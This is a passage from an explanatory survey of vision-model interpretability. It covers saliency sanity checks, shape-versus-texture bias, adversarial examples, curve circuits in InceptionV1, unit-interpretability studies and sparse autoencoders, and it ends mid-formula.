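After three layers, the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues found this in a real network, where the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. In their experiments, the variant Bach and colleagues had used for their network also lost most of the information from later layers, even though it passes back some negative relevance.

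Binder, Weber and colleagues, a group that includes most of the researchers behind the horse study, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. A heatmap made of random noise does extremely well on it, because the noise is different every time. They also argued that a good heatmap should sometimes stay similar when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the lake should have little relevance whatever weights the later layers have. When they tested the methods by blurring image regions in the order given by each heatmap, relevance propagation and guided backpropagation identified the important regions better than the gradient methods did.

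Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests, so its earlier failure may be partly due to the choice of pictures.

Recent work has not settled the matter. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of why heatmaps from this family of methods do well in tests that cover up image regions but barely change when the network's weights are randomised. The two results are compatible because a heatmap that always highlights the main object will usually mark regions that matter, even if it cannot show why the network chose one category over another. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation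 test to a new type of network, finds that the heatmaps change a lot, and concludes that they show what the model uses. Binder's result with random noise means that the test alone does not support this conclusion.

These doubts mainly affect the finding that the network recognised sheep by their outline. That finding depends on heatmaps from a method that tends to ignore the final layers, and an edge detector would have highlighted the same outline. The Fisher vector heatmaps are computed by working back through only a few steps, starting with the classifier's own weights, and the experiments with erased and pasted tags confirm what they showed. Those experiments also confirm that the network did not need the tag.

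## Whether trained networks recognise shape or texture

Heatmaps in the horse study suggested that the network recognised sheep by their outline, but they were weak evidence. A more direct test is to show a network pictures whose shape and texture point to different answers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) did this and found that common networks usually followed the texture. Many researchers had assumed that networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Later studies dispute what the result means.

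### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The test pictures came from style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while keeping its layout. One combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent, and no kind of cat was among its top three predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. They used only originals that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The measure counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

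shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For example, a network whose label matches the shape in 20 images, the texture in 60 and neither in 20 has a shape bias of 20/80, or 25 per cent.

| Who classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 after training on restyled pictures | 81% |

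In a second experiment, shown in the last row, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. The architecture was unchanged, so the bias towards texture must have come largely from the training pictures.

The new network also had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6 per cent on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which it had not been trained on. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.4 per cent on the restyled ones. Training on both collections and then continuing on ordinary photographs raised top-1 accuracy from 76.1 to 76.7 per cent. Using the resulting network as the basis of a PASCAL object detector raised mean average precision from 70.7 to 75.1 per cent. Training on restyled pictures alone made a network more robust to most kinds of distortion but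 less robust to blur.

### Recognising objects from small patches

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet rewards the use of texture because of an earlier result. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) had shown that small patches are enough to recognise most ImageNet pictures. Brendel and Bethge altered ResNet-50 so that each of its final feature vectors depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide. A linear classifier gives every patch a score for every category, and the network averages the scores over all patches. The average ignores where each patch was, as a count of visual words does. They called these networks BagNets, after the older "bag-of-features" systems.

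The 17-pixel version had a top-5 accuracy of 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet, and the 33-pixel version reached 87.6 per cent. The older systems had reached at most 75 per cent. A BagNet can therefore far outperform a system built on SIFT by describing each patch better, without using the arrangement of an object's parts.

This design also makes part of the decision easy to explain. The score is an average over patches, so a heatmap of patch scores shows exactly what each patch contributed, without a method such as relevance propagation. For the tench, a large fish, Brendel and Bethge found that many of the highest-scoring patches showed fingers against a green background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. But the heatmap does not explain how the network's many learned layers turn the 33×33 pixels of a patch into its score.

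A model that ignores how parts are arranged can score a picture of loose parts higher than the complete object. If each wheel adds 3 to the total for "bicycle", the frame 2 and the saddle 1, a complete bicycle gets 9 and a picture of five loose wheels gets 15.

BagNets show that ordinary networks could do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, but not whether these networks ignore it. When Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on pictures that a program had scrambled into textures, its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found these pictures much harder to recognise. They also compared the effects of covering several separated parts of a picture one at a time with the effect of covering them all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up to the combined effect. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of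 deeper and more accurate networks, which evidently combine information over longer distances.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict test favours texture in networks and shape in people. The repainted pictures carry over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. The texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the picture than the object does. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

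*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second criticism. It reports that removing the texture from the background, without changing the networks, raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled pictures did.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 pictures. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

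| Who classified the pictures | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces than when their texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced this dependence in the same architecture, and CLIP behaved most like people. When tested the same way, networks for satellite images depended more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour.

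The two experiments can disagree because the cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, while the suppression test measures whether it can still classify images when one cue is removed. Suppose a matching texture adds 3 to a category's score and a matching shape adds 2. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 and "cat" gets 2. The network follows texture in every such image, so its shape bias is zero. If a filter removes the texture from a photograph of an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets 2 and every other category gets 0, so the network is still right. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so a network can prefer texture even if it could classify them by shape alone.

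The researchers also use the word "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape.

The suppression test also has problems. The smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, by Burgert and colleagues' measurements, so the 80 per cent that ResNet-50 kept does not show how well it would do without any texture. Shuffling tiles creates false edges where they meet. A tile in the 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, and fewer than 3 per cent of the possible 33-pixel windows fit entirely inside a single tile, so most patches would be damaged even for a BagNet, which ignores their arrangement. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the leftover cues and the artefacts. Their results are good evidence that networks differ from people and that training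 can narrow the gap, but weaker evidence about which cue matters most.

### Newer measurements

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained.

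Their alternative shows each cue separately, using ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. They rank the network's answers for each image and average 1/rank of the correct label, so first place scores 1 and fourth place scores 0.25. On this test ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The figure depends on the categories chosen, and easier textures would raise it. Among networks with the same architecture but different training, the more accurate ones used both cues better. Two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, had a shape preference.

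Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, also rely on shape more than ResNet-50 does. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape biases between 53 and 74 per cent on the original cue-conflict images when models chose from a list of categories. CLIP, which many of these models use to process images, scored about 60 per cent. Given the flaws in the images, these figures are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much each one uses shape.

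### How tiny changes add up

People can see both shape and texture, but networks can also respond to patterns that people do not notice, as adversarial perturbations show. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to alter a model's output without changing what a person recognises in it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows that even a linear classifier can be vulnerable. Consider a made-up classifier for grey pictures of 100×100 pixels. Each of its 10,000 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01, and it answers "dog" if the score is above zero. A certain picture scores −30. Now raise every pixel with a positive weight by one brightness level out of 255, and lower every pixel with a negative weight by one. Each change adds 0.01 to the score, so together they add

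10,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 100.

The score rises to 70 and the answer becomes "dog", although no pixel has changed by more than one level. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The total also depends on the number of pixels, so in a 10×10 picture with the same weights, the chosen changes would add only 1.

For a deep network, the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel takes the place of the weights. The linear account is incomplete. A network that replaces negative values with zero follows a different linear formula in each small region of the space of possible images. If the account were fully correct, an image and its altered version would usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses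 more region boundaries than a random direction.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these errors come from patterns that do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws that better training would remove. In a task with two labels, y = +1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over all images x is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image.

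For example, a feature that averages 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats has a usefulness of 0.5. If the permitted changes can move it by at most 0.2, its worst-case usefulness is 0.3, so it is robust. If they can move it by 0.8, its worst-case usefulness is −0.3 and it points to the wrong animal, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature, because it depends only on how well they predict the label.

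To test whether non-robust features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They took each training picture, such as one of a dog, and chose a new category at random, such as "cat". They changed the picture slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, almost every label in the new training set looked wrong. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

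The new network classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by guessing. It had learned to recognise real cats by training on pictures that looked like dogs, ships and frogs. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objects that the perturbations may also contain faint traces of robust features. He estimates that these can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy. A second version of the experiment partly answers this objection. Ilyas and colleagues relabelled each category as one fixed other category, so every dog was labelled "cat". Training on visibly dog-like features therefore pushed the new network towards the wrong answer, but it still classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

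In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore just faults in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and consider it consistent with their view that perturbations work across networks that have learned the same brittle features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates adversarial examples that exploit brittle features from those that do not.

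It is less clear what the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many belong to features people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that are small enough for a slight change to disrupt. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that brittle patterns can predict labels in these collections, but does not show that they would be useful elsewhere.

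Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that if a network's decision depends on patterns people cannot see, an explanation made only of things people recognise must leave out part of the cause.

### Training against perturbations

Adversarial training changes the objective. Before each update of the weights, the program searches for the permitted change that most increases the network's error on each training picture, then trains on the changed picture with its original label. In symbols, it looks for weights that minimise

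average over pictures of [ max over permitted δ of error(x + δ, y) ],

where δ is the change to picture x. This discourages the use of non-robust features, but also takes away information that helps with ordinary pictures.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary model. Its accuracy falls to 75.3 per cent when a standard set of attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, robust models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models with the same architecture. The scores under attack cover only the attacks that researchers tried, and proving that no permitted change can succeed requires other methods.

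More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes and projected that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because some attacks changed what the picture appeared to show. For the same reason, people in a small study also scored only about 90 per cent on the attacked pictures.

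Robust networks still don't classify as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which a pair of robust ImageNet networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each of the four networks agreed with individual people about half the time, but the average had to be 50 per cent because exactly one network in each pair must agree with the person.

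A better test compared people with 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. The networks' answers matched people's 67.3 per cent of the time, while people's answers matched each other's 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures are unusual by design, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

### How far a designer can choose the cue

The designers of HOG could write a formula that made it insensitive to added brightness. The designer of a learned system mostly works indirectly, by choosing the training pictures, the objective and the architecture. These choices can make a cue useless or unavailable, but they do not specify which of the remaining cues the network will use. For example, when Brendel and Bethge prevented their network from using the overall shape of a fish, it learned to use fingers as a cue.

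Researchers have found several indirect ways to encourage networks to use shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training schedule modelled on how human sight develops. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape when language guides the training of an image classifier.

Vision-language models seem to offer a more direct method, since a user can ask them to follow a particular cue. In the 2024 study, Gavrikov and colleagues could move one model's shape bias only between 49 and 72 per cent by changing the prompt. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to seven other conflicts between cues, such as two objects side by side, or the name of one object written across a picture of another. An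 optimisation program searched for the best prompt for each cue. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the chosen cue when its answer matched one of the cues in the picture.

| Chosen cue | Neutral prompt | Best prompt | Learned steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the left | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Written word | 12% | 99% | 98% |
| Object in the background | 47% | 63% | 97% |
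| Object shown only in fine detail | 44% | 58% | 87% |
| Object shown only in the blue channel | 20% | 29% | 30% |

Prompts worked well for position and writing but poorly for the other cues. To find out why, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify the object in each cue from the model's activations. At the best layer, these classifiers were 96 to 99 per cent accurate for position, but at most 86 per cent for foreground and background and at most 49 per cent for the colour channels. A prompt can't select information that the image-processing part of the model has not passed on in a usable form.

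Giving examples in the prompt hardly helped. When the examples followed the written word, models could usually describe the rule, but they applied it in only 3 to 35 per cent of cases. A correct description of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the model will follow it.

The steering tokens in the last column are 32 lists of numbers that the researchers added to the image patches inside the model, without changing its weights. They trained a separate set for each cue on pictures in which the cues conflicted. This gave them much better control over foreground, background and fine detail, but they again had to specify the cue through examples, and the method failed for some cues. With stronger training in another model, InternVL3.5-8B, over 90 per cent of the answers that matched one of the cues matched the chosen colour channel, but 12 to 28 per cent of all answers named an object that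 was not in the picture.

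## Reading curve detectors out of a trained network

In the experiments on shape and texture, researchers inferred what a network uses from its outputs. A group at OpenAI instead tried to work out what single units compute inside InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 also called GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that people can understand many of the network's units and also its circuits, which are sets of units and the weights that connect them.

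Their most detailed case was a family of ten units in an early layer, which they said detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. InceptionV1 had been trained only to predict ImageNet labels, not to find curves. Many researchers doubted that units in trained networks have such clear meanings. Curves were a good test case because they are only a small step beyond edge filters and are easy to draw on a computer. The units are also only a few layers from the pixels, so the group could trace every weight back to the input.

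### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It starts with random noise and uses backpropagation to compute how a slight change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then adjusts the pixels to raise the activation and repeats both steps.

Generating images to raise a curve unit's activation produced curves at one angle, even when the program also rewarded variety among the images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the images are evidence of what causes the unit to respond. Photographs alone are more ambiguous. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one curve unit, number 379, showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector.

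Feature visualisation can mislead, however. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added units to InceptionV1 that respond differently to photographs and synthetic images. An output could then respond to photographs of feathers while its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

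They also examined the unaltered network, comparing the activations caused by a visualisation of each category, such as "cat", with those caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the cat visualisation differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of aeroplanes or flowers did. The network therefore processes the visualisation differently from the photographs it is supposed to explain.

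Part of the problem is mathematical, because a visualisation shows where a unit's activation is highest or lowest but not what happens in between. If activations run from 0 to 1, someone who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller maximum error. They recommend using visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Their experiment on the unaltered network covered only units in the last layer, far from the curve detectors. Even so, the proof means that the claim about curves needs other evidence.

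### Photographs and drawn curves

Nick Cammarata of the OpenAI group labelled more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly each activated unit 379. His four labels were a curve at the expected angle, an imperfect curve, a curve at a very different angle, and none of these. The pictures that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves at the expected angle.

Unit 379 is active in only 11 per cent of cases, though, and usually weakly, so the group weighted each activation by its size. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 in 9 per cent of cases and 300 in 1 per cent. The weak activations contribute 0.9 to its average and the strong ones 3, so the strong ones account for 77 per cent of its output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of unit 379's output.

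The group attributes much of the remainder to labelling errors, because they found faint curves in many of the other pictures when they looked more closely. This is plausible, but they used a form of feature visualisation to find those curves, so the check was not fully independent. The photographs show that curves excite the unit strongly, but the cause of its weak activations is less certain.

With drawn curves, the group could change one property at a time. The best drawings raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Each unit responded to a narrow range of angles but a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. Sharp corners activated the units less, but activation rose as the group rounded the corners. When the group rotated photographs of curves, one unit's activation fell as its neighbour's rose. Together the ten units covered most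 of the circle, with a few gaps.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved an activation by several standard deviations, so a unit can have a clear meaning and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The units also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, a behavior that an engineer writing a curve detector would probably not have included. The group considered several explanations, including wheel spokes, fur and a side effect of how the network builds the detector, but could not settle on one.

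### Reading the weights

These experiments examine only the unit's inputs and outputs. The group also studied how the network builds the unit. The full curve detectors take most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and those detectors are built from edge filters.

A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full one. The two grids below, which feed a full detector for arches, are invented but have the same kind of pattern as the real ones. The example leaves out the bottom two rows of each grid, where every weight is zero.

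```
from early detector          from early detector
for arches                   for upside-down arches
0  1  1  1  0                 0 -1 -1 -1  0
1  0  0  0  1                -1  0  0  0 -1
1  0  0  0  1                -1  0  0  0 -1
```

Suppose the image contains an arch that passes through the seven positions with a weight of 1. If the early arch detector has an activation of 1 at each position and the upside-down detector has an activation of 0.1, the total is 7 − 0.7 = 6.3. A straight line along the top row might activate both early detectors weakly, at 0.3. The total is then 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the full detector does not respond to the line.

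The positive weights thus form a picture of the curve. Olah and colleagues report this pattern for every pair of early and full detectors at similar angles. When the angles are opposite, they report negative weights along the curve. The pattern rotates with the detector's angle, so a person who understands one detector largely understands the other nine. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed into units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, where one would expect curves to be useful.

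This reading is still a simplification. The grids the group displayed combine two steps of the network and leave out a non-linear function between them. The group also does not understand the role of many smaller weights, so a rare second cause of activation remains possible.

Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. InceptionV1 has separate sets of units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each set suppresses the other. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. Researchers could point to a learned feature to explain this failure, much as HP's engineers could point to a measured contrast when their webcam failed.

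### Writing the weights by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their understanding in a harder way by building a curve detector from scratch, without copying any learned weights. A small Python program set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units across five layers. It followed the steps the group had read from InceptionV1, from edge filters to lines, then early curves, then full curves.

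The hand-written units responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did over a range of radii and angles. They handled changes in colour and texture less well, whereas the learned units largely ignore such changes. The hand-written version therefore captured how the network assembles a curve but left out some of what makes the learned detector work on photographs.

Even so, the experiment turned a learned feature back into a designed one. A person wrote its formula, could state the purpose of each layer, and needed no training data to set the weights, but the design came from the network. The group describes finding curves in varied natural images as arguably an unsolved problem in classical computer vision, so an engineer in 2005 could not have looked up this method. The group also built a prototype that uses the learned units to trace curves in photographs, but expected dedicated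 classical programs to do better.

The group at first expected to understand the curve family in a week, but spent months on it. At the time of his talk, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. He added that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. InceptionV1 was already six years old, and small by the standards of the time.

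Some of this knowledge may carry over to other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, though they call their evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and compares them. Together, these detectors also cover the full range of angles.

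The group also found features that nobody had thought to look for. One family of units responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. This contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, and later units use it to detect object boundaries.

### Units that respond to several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and feature visualisation produces all three rather than a shape they share. Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read, because if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 pairs of meanings.

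Olah and colleagues suggest that networks mix features because this lets them use fewer units. One layer has a unit that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly respond to dogs, instead of keeping a separate car unit. They call this superposition.

In a made-up example, four units, A to D, can represent four features if each feature has its own unit, but six if each feature activates a different pair of units. A later unit can detect the pair AB by adding A and B and subtracting C and D. If every pair has a detector like this and only the feature AB is present, the AB detector gives 2, detectors for pairs that share one unit with AB, such as AC, give 0, and the CD detector gives −2. The method fails if AB and CD occur together, because all four units are then active and every detector gives 0. Cars and dogs seldom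 fill the same part of a picture, so a network can usually represent both with the same units without this problem.

Looking at single units can miss features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a larger learned dictionary. Some entries closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at angles the known units did not cover. The original network already contained these detectors, but they were spread over several units.

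The original group also noticed units that responded to curves at two very different angles. Gorton found that one broke down mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third entry that still responded to both angles. This third entry shrank when the autoencoder had to use fewer entries at a time, so it was probably an artefact of the method. Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim to have tested how often such units can be split.

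Researchers may have counted ten detectors because they were looking at individual units. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, found that the curve units and Gorton's extra detectors all read from one continuous structure in the activations. In a simplified picture, a network could store the angle of a curve as two numbers, its cosine and sine. A curve at 30 degrees would be (0.87, 0.50). A detector for 0 degrees would output 0.87, a detector for 90 degrees would output 0.50, and one could define a detector for any angle in between. The earlier description of each unit still holds, but the units are better seen as samples from a continuous range of angles than as ten separate features.

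### Whether people can predict what excites a unit

The OpenAI group were experts who chose which units to study closely. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well ordinary people understand units chosen at random. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

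The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. When the example images were photographs, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. No network was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and more accurate networks were no easier to read than less accurate ones. Feature visualisations helped participants less than photographs did for every network.

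The 80 per cent came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, the researchers instead took the photographs from around the top and bottom 1 per cent of activations. Scores fell sharply, and with feature visualisations they were close to chance. Participants could recognise what activated a unit most, but had little idea how it behaved otherwise. But they saw only 18 images and never saw the weights. The study is good evidence that larger networks do not become easier to read at a glance, but it does not test whether months of work on one network would succeed.

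Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar images look. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the program rated GoogLeNet the easiest to read, and more accurate networks tended to be harder. Within a single training run, the units of a ResNet-50 became much easier to read during the first pass through the data, then gradually harder as accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that the network learns simple features such as colours first, then replaces them with more complex ones. In a first test, sparse autoencoders did not systematically improve the scores, which is a reason for caution about Gorton's hand-picked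 examples.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been guessing, and scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They could apparently rule out one photograph because it resembled the weakly activating examples. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, so the transformer's score was further above its new baseline than ResNet-50's. The automated score simulates the same task, so its rankings may share the flaw.

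Colin and colleagues devised two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw examples of a feature and either clicked where it appeared in a new picture or described it in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and the analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table shows the results for six vision transformers. On the clicking task, a score of 50 means chance performance and 100 is perfect.

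| Network | Training data | Clicking score | Confidence in descriptions (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captioned pictures | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled pictures | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captioned pictures | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 71.0 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose networks at the bottom of the table all scored below ViT-B, a network of similar size that had learned from labels. People's descriptions of their features also matched the pictures less well and varied more from person to person. Colin and colleagues found no link between how readable a network was and how well it performed on other tasks. With only six networks, they could have missed a moderate link in either direction, so this doesn't overturn the negative trend across 835 networks.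 Better performance did not make features easier to read in either study.

Networks were easier to understand when their features were active in a small part of the picture. Designers can therefore aim for such local features, and DINOv3, whose training encourages them, did better than DINOv2. People's confidence was a poor measure of their understanding, since they were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the network on which they had the lowest clicking score.

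## Splitting a vision model's activity into named features

The features that Colin and colleagues asked people to describe came from sparse autoencoders, now a common tool for studying image encoders. Image encoders, such as DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, are networks that turn a picture into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Researchers try to name each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, such as "dog" or "tower", and to change the encoder's behaviour by strengthening or removing entries.

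### More features than units

In the general form of superposition, a network stores each feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many units, and it stores more directions than it has units. The linear representation hypothesis adds that the concepts people recognise correspond to such directions. In symbols, the layer's activations, x, are approximately

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

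where each f is a direction and each a is the strength of that feature in the picture. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of units, and most of the strengths are zero for any one picture.

In a layer of 768 units, at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. Far more can be nearly at right angles, because the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04, and a cosine of 0 is a right angle. Features represented by these directions therefore interfere little with one another as long as only a few are active at once.

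A made-up layer with two units and three features shows the problem with reading single units. The feature "wheel" has the direction (1, 0), "grass" has (0, 1) and "dog" has (0.6, 0.8), though most directions in a real network would overlap far less. A dog of strength 5 produces the activations (3, 4). The first unit responds to wheels and dogs, and the second to grass and dogs. Someone who studied the units separately would find none that stands for dogs alone, even though the layer represents them.

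### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for these directions using only the activations. It has two steps:

z = max(0, Wx + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

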